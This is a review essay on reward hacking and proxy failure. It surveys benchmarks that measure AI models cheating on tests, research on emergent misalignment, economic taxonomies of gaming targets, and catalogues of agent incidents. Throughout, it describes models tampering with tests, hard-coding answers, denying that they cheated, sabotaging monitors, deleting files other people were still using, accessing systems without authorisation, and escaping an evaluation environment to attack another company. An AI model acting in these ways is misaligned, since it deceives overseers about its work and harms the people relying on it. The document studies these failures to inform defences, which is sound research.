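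Monitors can miss exploits that nobody anticipated. To avoid having to guess what models would exploit, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits by adding files to 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. They then wrote a program to flag any model that used them. Some games had a hidden solution or a bug in the rules, while others let a player read or edit its opponent's instructions. Among 12 models, the average rate of exploitation ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

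Cheating rates differ widely between types of exploit, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution, but it exploited the planted bugs in 28% of its runs. GLM-5.1 opened hidden solutions in 10% of runs and read its opponent's instructions in 60%. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour in another. They also found that a model that cheated once in a series of Wordle games almost always cheated again. Their detection is exact for the exploits they planted, but it misses any others. It also counts opening a solution file as cheating even if the model doesn't use it.

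### Telling cheating from honest failure

Developers who cannot plant exploits need another way to detect gaming. Gabor and colleagues compared three detectors with human review: hidden tests, a record of changes to the test files, and a language model acting as judge. They used 154 hard contest problems where the agents could see and edit the tests.

Hidden tests detected cheating less reliably than one might expect. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were cheating, three were partial methods that happened to suit the visible tests, and four were honest mistakes, such as a correct program that ran too slowly. Three other partial methods passed every visible and hidden test. The best judges made almost no errors on clearly worded problems, but the comparison included only 12 true cases of cheating, and nobody reviewed most of the solutions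 that no detector had flagged. Judges may also struggle with larger programs. *ImpossibleBench* reports that they caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) relies on hidden tests alone to detect gaming. Its 30 tasks range from a small program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests exercise each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine features as a real user would. The measure is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

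Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, so the visible scores could not be used to tell good software from bad, but scores on the hidden tests differed widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of the test inputs.

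Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which goes too far, because an agent can build each feature honestly and still fail to make them work together. Khalifa and colleagues warn that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not enough to prove cheating, and the honest mistakes in *EvilGenie* support this warning. The gap is better read as a measure of how far visible tests overstate the quality of the work, whatever the cause. People who have to use the software may care more about that than about whether the agent cheated.

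### Instructions and access

Clear instructions can greatly reduce cheating. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions Zhong and colleagues tried and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 end the task and ask for human help brought the rate down to 9%, but this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

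Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable problems. Letting models read the tests but not change them preserved more of their performance, though it left other ways to cheat.

Other studies found instructions less reliable. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges with increasingly stern warnings. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces results from a 2025 experiment by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a request to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended.

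### How training makes cheating common

Thaman's results include a comparison of two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, which was then trained mainly to imitate examples, cheated in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, cheated in 13.9%. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

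Khalifa and colleagues ran a more controlled test. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in the TV game Countdown, and write the answer into a program. The models could edit both the problem and the test. A separate calculation, not used in training, checked whether the arithmetic was right. Of eight models that went directly into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the task.

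The researchers then trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying the same reinforcement learning as before. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After the reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, cheated more than 96% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed close to zero.

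The cheating examples made cheating frequent enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. When Khalifa and colleagues removed these examples beforehand, cheating stayed near zero and true success reached about 78%, the best result of any remedy they tried. Penalising detected cheating also worked. Instructions not to tamper with the tests suppressed cheating too, but they damaged honest performance, and true success fell to zero with the stricter wording.

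The cheating also spread to other tasks. On a standard set of short programming problems, the share of passing solutions that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another. The models had learned to tamper with the problem or the test, but on these problems they mostly copied visible answers into the program. They had apparently learned a general tendency to exploit checks as well as one particular trick.

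In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained Qwen 3 models on them by reinforcement learning. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to cheat, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

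These findings are compatible. The Countdown problems all had the same simple weakness, whereas EleutherAI spread many kinds of weakness across its problems, so a model was less likely to find any one of them often enough to learn to exploit it. Most of the models in the Countdown study also needed examples before they cheated much.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying kind of spread, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. They told a model about possible cheats, either in its prompt or through artificial documents added to its training data, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. According to Rogero, the misbehaviour included deception, disrupting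 monitors and sabotaging safety research.

Further training on human feedback stopped the misbehaviour in casual conversation but not in more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, worked better. A model that cheats is then following instructions, so training does not reward it for disobedience. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why this works, that later research found gaps in it, and that MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend combining it with other safeguards. When Khalifa and colleagues tried it, cheating nearly disappeared once they removed the permission, but honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered.

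Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. All four learned to cheat under most training settings when the prompt described the cheats and forbade them, and two of the four did when they knew the cheats only from documents.

The wider misconduct was much less consistent. Average misconduct over six tests reached 12.8% in one of the worst runs, but most of this came from a single test, Frame Colleague, where the rate was 65%. Two of the models also became more prone to misconduct after training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. Part of the misconduct may therefore come from training on documents about cheating. A later Anthropic study, from August 2026, again found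 that learned cheating led to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This happens in some models, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

At the start of December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

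Gray Swan defines cheating broadly to cover tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Few of the other benchmarks would have counted this as cheating.

The published rates therefore measure different things.

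| Benchmark | What the figure counts | Reported range |
|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench* | Impossible tasks passed | 1–76% for GPT-5 alone, under strict instructions |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Runs with at least one exploit, on standard tasks | 0–13.9% |
| *EvilGenie* | Solutions that store answers or alter tests, on clearly worded problems | 0.7–2.1% for three coding agents |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | Series of three games with at least one planted exploit used | 8.5–28.5% |
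| *SpecBench* | Visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate | Up to 21 points on short tasks and 100 on long ones |
| *Frontier Hazard Tracker* | Runs with cheating, averaged over scenarios | 0.8–62.8% |

The measured rate of cheating depends on the unit counted. If a model had a 10% chance of cheating in each game, independently, it would cheat at least once in 27% of three-game series. Kouremetis gives a real example from audits of a single cybersecurity benchmark. One audit found cheating in 0.3% of logs and another in 3.4% of successful runs, while Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful runs. Only 41.5% of runs in that last study succeeded, so the same cheating amounts to about 15% of all runs. The audits also covered different models and detected cheating in different ways. Models can be safely compared only within one benchmark, and even then the comparison may not carry over to other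 tasks.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

Rogero's review finds the evidence mixed. Much of the disagreement makes sense if we split the chance of cheating into three parts:

chance that honest work falls short × chance of finding a shortcut × chance of taking it

A more capable model fails at fewer tasks but finds shortcuts in a larger share of those it fails, so its cheating rate can rise or fall. Suppose a weak model fails at 60% of tasks, finds a shortcut in 10% of those and takes it half the time, so that it cheats in 3% of tasks. A stronger model that fails at 20%, finds a shortcut in 60% of those and also takes it half the time cheats in 6%. If the stronger model failed at only 4% of tasks, it would cheat in 1.2% and look more honest than the weak model, despite being just as willing to cheat. This example is simplified, since models sometimes cheat when honest work would have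 succeeded.

Honest work always falls short in *ImpossibleBench*, so the first part of the formula is 1 for every model. More capable models generally cheated more there, as the formula predicts, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps, but the gap is poor evidence of a model's inclination to cheat because it includes honest failures, which are more common in weaker models.

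Gabor and colleagues found no clear trend in cheating over time across all the models they tested, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that better models can solve more of a fixed set of problems without cheating, so the cheating may have moved to harder tasks. Thaman's results on harder task versions show why this is plausible.

On the logic puzzles of Helff and colleagues, GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than the smaller GPT-5 nano. But GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts as its reasoning effort rose, even though it also solved more puzzles without them.

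Results for 2026 models are just as mixed. Rogero cites a study in which the software company Cursor found more cheating in more capable models, except among GPT models. In the same study, an auditing model classified 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on one benchmark as coming from retrieving a known solution. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way.

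The UK AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. Most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The institute attributes the behaviour largely to how developers train their models, not to capability alone.

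That explanation fits the evidence best. Training changes the third part of the formula, the chance of taking a shortcut, and its effect can outweigh the other two parts. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available and has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests. But a low rate on today's tasks does not guarantee a low rate on harder ones, where honest work fails more often.

Rogero is more confident that capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. The rate of cheating doesn't show this, because it counts trivial and dangerous exploits equally. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers.

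## Catalogues from economics and general theory

Knowing how often people or AI models game a measure is not enough to stop them, because different failures need different remedies. An audit can uncover a falsified waiting list, but it won't help if the figures are accurate and managers have neglected something the target left out. A catalogue of failures should help people work out what went wrong, predict what might go wrong next and choose a remedy. Its classes should therefore cover most cases, call for different remedies and be distinct enough that two people would usually sort a case the same way.

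### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Steven Kerr published one of the best-known collections of proxy failures in 1975. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its payments by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" because customers complained about underpayments but rarely about overpayments.

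In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists assessed whether elderly or disabled people were competent to manage their own affairs. They earned $325 for finding someone incompetent and $125 for finding them competent. Of the 598 cases opened and closed in 1993, 570 resulted in a finding of incapacity. Kerr implies that the fees were to blame, but doesn't compare the county with places that paid a flat fee, and most people who reach such a hearing may really be incapacitated.

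Kerr suggests four causes of bad reward systems:

- Managers like simple standards that they can count.
- They reward the parts of a job that are easiest to see.
- They may be hypocritical, and already getting the behaviour they want.
- They may put morality or fairness ahead of efficiency.

The first two causes overlap because work that is easy to see is usually easy to count. Whatever the cause, Kerr recommends first finding out what the organisation currently rewards.

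Hypocrisy is the most useful item on the list because it raises the possibility that nothing has failed. If a manager privately wants good figures more than good work, a measure that produces good figures has served its purpose. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) offers a kinder explanation, which is that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it. We therefore need to know what the goal was before we can say a proxy failed.

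### The side effects of published figures

Smith (1995), in *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, lists eight harmful effects. Goddard and Smith (2001), in *Performance Measurement in the New NHS*, add a ninth, complacency, and give examples from health care.

| Effect | Meaning | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Neglecting work that nobody measures | Managers concentrate on waiting lists and neglect other care | Measure more of the work |
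| Suboptimisation | Meeting local targets at the expense of the whole system | Hospitals shorten stays, leaving more work for family doctors and social services | Make the organisations jointly responsible |
| Myopia | Neglecting the long term | Treatment takes priority over prevention | Set longer-term targets, and measure steps such as screening |
| Measure fixation | Pursuing the measure instead of its purpose | A "hello" nurse greets emergency patients to meet a five-minute target | Involve front-line staff in setting targets |
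| Complacency | Settling for an adequate ranking | A hospital with average surgical survival stops trying to improve | Set targets based on its own past results |
| Misrepresentation | Manipulating the data | Unfavourable patient surveys go missing | Audit the data |
| Misinterpretation | Ignoring other influences on the figures | A league table of death rates ignores how ill the patients were | Ask experts to interpret the figures |
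| Gaming | Changing behaviour for strategic advantage | Managers hold back this year to get an easier target next year | Set targets using results from similar organisations |
| Ossification | Becoming unable to change because the measures are too rigid | A target for day surgery discourages newer treatments that need no admission | Review the measures regularly |

"Gaming" here has the narrower meaning of strategic behaviour, such as keeping a score down. The "hello" nurse example, which most people would call gaming, comes under measure fixation. Smith also traces some of the effects to the people who use the data. Misinterpretation happens when they can't process the figures correctly, and ossification when they can't respond to new circumstances.

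Goddard and Smith acknowledge that the effects may overlap. Tunnel vision, suboptimisation and myopia are all ways of neglecting something the measure omits, whether other work, other organisations or the future. They are still worth separating, because a hospital that neglects prevention needs a different remedy from one that passes its work to social services.

Goddard and Smith also rate eleven remedies against the nine effects. Involving staff at all levels and not relying exclusively on the indicators for control both help with every effect, so an organisation can adopt them without first working out which effects it has. Other remedies can do harm if the organisation gets this wrong. For example, demanding an improvement every year counteracts complacency but encourages gaming, because a good year leads to a harder target.

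### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

Bevan and Hood identify three types of gaming in the history of Soviet production targets. The first two explain why the remedies for complacency conflict with the remedies for gaming.

The ratchet effect occurs when planners base next year's target on this year's results. Managers who expect to stay in their jobs then have a reason not to do too well. For example, a sensible Soviet factory director might beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%.

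A threshold effect occurs when everyone has the same target. The target gives people below it a reason to improve, but people above it can let their performance decline. For example, an ambulance service that already reaches 85% of urgent calls on time gains nothing by exceeding a 75% target.

Basing targets on each organisation's own past results reduces the threshold effect but strengthens the ratchet effect, while a common target does the opposite. An authority therefore has to know which effect it faces before it changes how it sets targets.

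Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of something important that nobody measures. For example, the government wanted family doctors in England to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair that many practices had responded by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead.

Bevan and Hood also use this label for ambulance trusts that altered their recorded response times. This makes the class too broad, because it combines concealment, which an audit can expose, with gaming like the doctors', which needs a wider measure or a different rule.

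Bevan and Hood also sort people by motive, which helps predict how well a target will work. "Saints" report their own failures, while "honest triers" don't volunteer them but don't manipulate the figures. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject those goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. A target that works well among honest triers may fail badly among reactive gamers. Governments rarely know the mix of types, and the target can change it, because honest managers may start to game when they see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

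### Four causes of failure

Scott Garrabrant's 2017 blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* takes a more abstract approach, sorting failures by how the link between proxy and goal breaks. Most of its examples use basketball, with height as a proxy for ability.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting a high score also selects a large error | A random person seven feet tall is probably a worse player than the best player, who is 6 ft 3 in | Still choose the highest score, but expect less, and look for a more accurate proxy |
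| Extremal | Extreme scores occur under conditions unlike those in which people observed the relationship | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11 in, needed leg braces to walk | Choose a high score but not an extreme one |
| Causal | Someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal | A person who wants to be taller takes up basketball | Check what causes what, or choose among existing cases |
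| Adversarial | Other people manipulate the proxy for their own ends | Aspiring professionals lie about their height | Keep the measure secret |

The scheme includes a useful test for causal failure, since this kind of failure disappears if we only choose among existing cases without changing their scores. Its weakest remedy is the one for adversarial failure. *Goodhart Taxonomy* predicts that secrecy will fail against a superintelligent adversary. The only other idea it offers is to optimise a very simple proxy so hard that adversaries have little influence over the result, and it says this is not a good plan.

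Manheim and Garrabrant divide three of the classes further. Extremal failure can come from model insufficiency, when people have fitted too simple a relationship to limited data. Pupils who do up to an hour of homework a night may learn more with every extra minute, but a straight line fitted to their results would badly mispredict the effect of four hours. Extremal failure can also come from a change in regime, when the relationship itself is different at extreme values. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Better analysis of the existing data might reveal the curve in the first case, but only evidence from the new conditions would help in the second.

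Causal failure has three subtypes, which depend on where the regulator intervenes:

- **Shared cause.** The regulator changes something that affects both proxy and goal, as in the earlier example of a teacher who trains every student in test-taking.
- **Intermediary.** The regulator changes something on the path from goal to proxy. If good health gives children energy and energy makes them run faster, caffeine might improve their running times without improving their health.
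- **Metric manipulation.** The regulator changes the proxy alone, for instance when a teacher raises pupils' grades.

Adversarial failure also has three subtypes. One is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. The bounty gave people a reason to raise the proxy, the number of dead cobras, and they did so in a way the authorities had overlooked.

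In the non-causal cobra effect, people respond to an incentive by selecting instead of intervening. A school that earns a bonus for high marks might hire the teachers whose classes scored best last year, many of whom were just lucky.

The remaining subtype, which Manheim and Garrabrant name after Campbell's law, requires no incentive from the regulator. Suppose half of all schools drill their pupils for exams and, independently, half use a certain firm's software, which has no effect on marks. An education authority plans to copy the schools with the highest marks. A consultant who works for the firm shortlists only schools that do both or neither. Half of the shortlisted schools use the software, as in the whole population, so the list looks balanced. But the schools with the highest marks will mostly be those that drill, and every shortlisted school that drills also uses the software, so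 the authority will probably conclude that the software works.

The four classes partly overlap, because three describe how a relationship breaks and the adversarial class describes who breaks it. Manheim and Garrabrant say that an adversary can work through any of the other mechanisms. Changing a pupil's grade is a causal failure if the teacher relies on the grades, but an adversarial one if somebody else uses them to judge the teacher. A full diagnosis must therefore identify both the mechanism and the person responsible.

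The remedy for a regressional failure also depends on how the error is distributed, as well as on the class of failure. If the error has a heavy tail, the option with the highest score can be a worse choice than one with a moderate score.

### Is regressional failure really a failure?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional class doesn't belong in the taxonomy. People seven feet tall are still better at basketball on average than people of 6 ft 3 in. Height was an imperfect measure of basketball ability before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse among very tall people. The post therefore suggests reserving the term "Goodhart" for failures beyond the error expected from an imperfect correlation.

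The objection is right about whether a proxy is useful, at least when ability and error are both normal. But even then the correlation falls among the top scorers, so the proxy becomes less informative. The post mentions this fall but expresses doubt that it is what Garrabrant meant. The distinction matters in practice because an authority that mistakes regressional failure for a breakdown might abandon the best proxy it has.

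*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also finds the adversarial class too broad. It suggests separating rewards whose best outcome is wrong from rewards that only mislead people on the way to the right outcome. Suppose a tax takes 10% of a person's whole income if they earn up to $50,000, and 15% of their whole income if they earn more. Someone who earns $50,000 pays $5,000, and someone who earns a dollar more pays about $7,500. A very high income still leaves people better off, but those just above the limit would gain by earning less. Smoothing the jump would solve this, whereas a reward with the wrong best outcome needs a new objective.

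Manheim replied that failures involving several parties are all single-party failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This supports using "adversarial" as a second label alongside a mechanism, rather than in place of one.

### Structure, function and randomness

A later typology comes from the research group Convergence Analysis, where Mateusz wrote it up from a colleague's ideas. It uses a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. In the simplest diagram, an action affects the goal, and the goal affects the measure. Someone using the diagram can be wrong about three aspects of it:

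- **Structure**, meaning which things affect which. An authority might think that homework causes high marks when able pupils simply do more homework.
- **Function**, meaning how much one thing changes another. The authority might expect the tenth hour of tuition to help as much as the first.
- **Randomness**, meaning how chance varies. The authority might underestimate the role of luck in a small school's results.

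Each mistake can arise in three ways. The person may have learned the wrong thing (a learning failure), the world may have changed since they learned it (a transfer failure), or their own action may have disrupted the relationship they relied on (a non-interference failure). Combining the mistakes with these origins gives nine classes. Mateusz says little about remedies, but the origins suggest some: better data for a learning failure, more recent data for a transfer failure, and testing the action itself for a non-interference failure.

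Mateusz treats Garrabrant's causal failures as errors of structure and extremal failures as errors of function. Regressional and adversarial failures fit the typology less well. Mateusz attributes regressional failure to the action affecting the measure directly as well as through the goal. But regressional failure can also occur when the action doesn't affect the measure, as when an authority picks the highest-scoring school from a finished list. Mateusz attributes adversarial failure to a change in the environment since the relationship was learned. This account is correct but omits that people often change their behaviour because of the measure, so non-interference failure is a better description.

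The claim that the typology is complete depends on the premise that all such failures come from misunderstanding. Manheim and Garrabrant argue instead that a causal failure can occur even if the regulator understands the relationships perfectly. The dispute is mostly about definitions. For Mateusz, a failure is an action we would not have chosen had we known its result. If an authority knows that a bonus will make marks less informative but pays it because pupils will learn more, Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a failure, but Mateusz would not.

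### One pattern in brains, markets and evolution

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, look for what proxy failures have in common. Their opening example is from Hanoi in 1902, when French officials paid for dead rats and later offered one cent for each tail. People began cutting off tails, perhaps leaving the rats alive to breed, and some people farmed rats. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their rats and the population surged.

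John and colleagues describe such cases with four roles. A regulator (the officials) has a goal (fewer rats) and uses a proxy (tails) to reward or select agents (the residents). Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and can be raised in ways partly independent of the goal. Whether the proxy then fails depends on what opposes the pressure.

Neither condition requires anyone to intend anything, so John and colleagues apply the account to brains and evolution as well as markets:

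- **Brains.** Dopamine acts as a proxy for the value of an action, and the agents are patterns of brain activity that compete for resources. An addictive drug raises dopamine directly, which strengthens the patterns that lead to taking it.
- **Markets.** Employees raise their performance indicators at the expense of the company's profits. If the company lets this go too far, it goes bankrupt.
- **Evolution.** Peahens choose mates by their tails, a proxy for the quality of their offspring. Tails can grow extravagant, but a peacock whose tail is too large will not survive.

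John and colleagues predict that proxy failure will be limited where the regulator itself faces selection, as a company does, but may persist where the regulator does not, as in some public institutions. They also expect failure to be more likely in more complex systems, but say that nobody has rigorously tested this.

The journal published 20 commentaries on the article. In one, Nonacs objects that the peahen example may not be a failure. The peahen's sons will inherit the tail and attract mates, so choosing a mate for his tail may spread her genes. John and colleagues accept this view as valid and reply that failure always depends on the choice of regulator, goal and agent. That is a reasonable answer, but it means no one can use their account to judge whether a proxy has failed without first choosing a goal.

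Two other objections concern remedies. Ullman and Bridgers argue that the residents of Hanoi probably understood what the officials wanted and deliberately took the offer literally. If so, stating the goal more clearly would not have helped, although it might help with a machine that cannot infer the purpose behind its reward. Fernández-Dols blames goals instead of proxies, arguing that no standard can capture an ideal such as justice and that proxies provide only an illusion of progress towards it. John and colleagues reply that an unattainable goal can still be worth approaching, though they agree that some goals deserve to be abandoned.

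Kapeller and colleagues point out that a proxy can fail without anyone optimising it. In response, John and colleagues distinguish open failure, where the proxy was poor for reasons unrelated to its use, from closed failure, where optimisation made it worse. For example, the number of public appearances by a university's staff may always have been a poor measure of the university's benefit to society, which would be an open failure. It becomes a closed failure if academics seek out pointless appearances to raise the count. Relying more heavily on the proxy can sometimes help with an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse.

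### One waiting-time target under each scheme

Suppose a government sets a maximum wait for hospital treatment and judges hospitals by how well they meet it. The table sorts eight things that could go wrong. English hospitals did cancel follow-up appointments and falsify waiting lists, but most of the other cases are hypothetical. A dash means the scheme has no obvious place for the case.

| What happens | Goddard and Smith | Bevan and Hood | Four causes | Aspect misjudged |
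|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital has the best figures because few local people fell ill that year | Misinterpretation | – | Regressional | Randomness |
| Waits become so short that surgeons operate on people who would soon have recovered anyway | – | – | Extremal | Function |
| Hospitals with short waits had healthier patients only because they were in richer areas, so cutting waits does not improve health | Misinterpretation | – | Causal | Structure |
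| Managers cancel follow-up appointments to see new patients on time | Tunnel vision | Output distortion | Adversarial | Structure |
| Staff falsify dates on the waiting list | Misrepresentation | Output distortion | Adversarial | Structure |
| Managers avoid beating the target so that next year's will be easier | Gaming | Ratchet effect | Adversarial | Structure |
| A hospital with short waits lets them lengthen to the limit | Complacency | Threshold effect | Adversarial | Function |
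| Ministers prefer good figures to accurate ones | – | – | – | – |

Goddard and Smith's list is the most helpful for the four cases in which hospitals respond to the target, because it separates problems that need different remedies. All four count as adversarial in the four-cause scheme, which is better at separating the first three cases, in which nobody is trying to beat the system. Someone designing a target could therefore use Goddard and Smith's longer list to anticipate how hospitals will react, and the first three of the four causes to check whether the target would make sense even if every hospital were honest.

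Kerr's causes explain why a government might choose a bad target, so they don't distinguish between the hospitals' responses. A fascination with objective standards, for example, could have led to nearly all of them. But only Kerr has a category for the ministers' behaviour, hypocrisy. If the ministers wanted good figures all along, the target has not failed from their point of view. Under John and colleagues' distinction, the lucky hospital and the misleading comparison between areas are open failures, and the four hospital responses are closed ones.

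## Catalogues in machine learning

The general schemes cover many AI failures, but machine-learning researchers have mostly built their own catalogues. Some collect incidents, and others sort failures by where the fault lies, such as in the reward, the judge that assigns it or the surrounding software.

### Early collections of surprises

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind began the best-known list in 2018 with the post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which merged several existing lists and invited readers to submit more. The list covers systems that literally satisfy the stated objective without doing what their designers intended. Krakovna calls this a "somewhat vague category" and limits it to clear hacks, leaving out solutions that are merely poor. DeepMind (2020) put the list at around 60 examples. Its growth was partly due to publicity. A comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of the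 post mentions new submissions "as a result of the recent attention".

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve designs on computers. Their programs make random changes to a set of candidates, keep those with the highest scores and repeat. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32.

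In one case, Karl Sims wanted virtual creatures made of blocks to learn to walk, and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, because falling turns height into speed. Sims had to let each creature settle before the scoring began.

Another story concerns GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. The scoring program compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score.

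In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Gentler stops scored better. The evolved software produced forces too large for the simulator to store, so the recorded force rolled over to zero and a disastrous landing earned a perfect score.

Lehman and colleagues put the creatures and the deleted files under "misspecified fitness functions" and the aircraft under "unintended debugging", which covers exploiting unknown bugs. The deleted files would also fit under "unintended debugging", since the scoring program should not have given full marks when the answers were missing. The other two groups contain solutions that were better than expected or resembled something in nature, so most are not proxy failures.

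These collections show that such failures happen and give designers ideas about what to check, but they can't show how often the failures happen. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat the failures as a nuisance, fix the bug and rerun the experiment, so most are never published. The lists also overlap. Krakovna's includes the aircraft case, so adding the two together would count it twice.

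### User reports from 2026

A much larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving. Its compilers gather public posts from GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X, and a language model sorts them into fourteen categories. A report can belong to several categories. The published figures leave out posts from X, records from the AI Incident Database and any report with a confidence below 0.9. The site gives counts for thirteen categories, eight of which are in the table.

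| Category | Share of all reports | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% | 1,566 |
| Other misalignment | 43.1% | 1,555 |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% | 622 |
| Sycophancy | 9.1% | 328 |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% | 237 |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% | 217 |
| Metric spoofing | 2.4% | 87 |
| Test tampering | 1.2% | 45 |

Despite the collection's name, only 6.0% of the reports are labelled "reward hacking". Adding metric spoofing and test tampering, which are also kinds of gaming, would bring the share to at most 9.7%. The compilers use "reward hacking" more broadly, arguing that overeagerness also comes from training that rewarded models more for finishing a task than for respecting limits. That may be true, but a user's report can't establish it. The user might see that a folder was deleted, but not the scores that shaped the model, and an agent that misread its instructions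 could have deleted the same folder.

The reports are still useful because they show that agents cause trouble in ordinary work as well as in tests, and a detailed report gives a developer something to reproduce. But the site describes them as "Reports, not verified events". The people who post on GitHub and Hacker News are also mostly programmers, so the collection provides little evidence of how agents behave in other settings, such as an accounts department. The compilers rate about 79% of the reports as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Those figures cover only the incidents people chose to post, which may be worse than what they usually see.

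Automatic labels add another source of error. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), GPT-5.5 labelled 35.4% of 491 confirmed hacks as deceptive, while a human labelled 24.0% of a random sample of 150 that way. Two language models that judged 420 runs of one task for *BAITBENCH* (2026) agreed on 86.4% of them, but mostly on runs in which neither found hacking. Both found hacking in only 41 runs, and they disagreed about 57.

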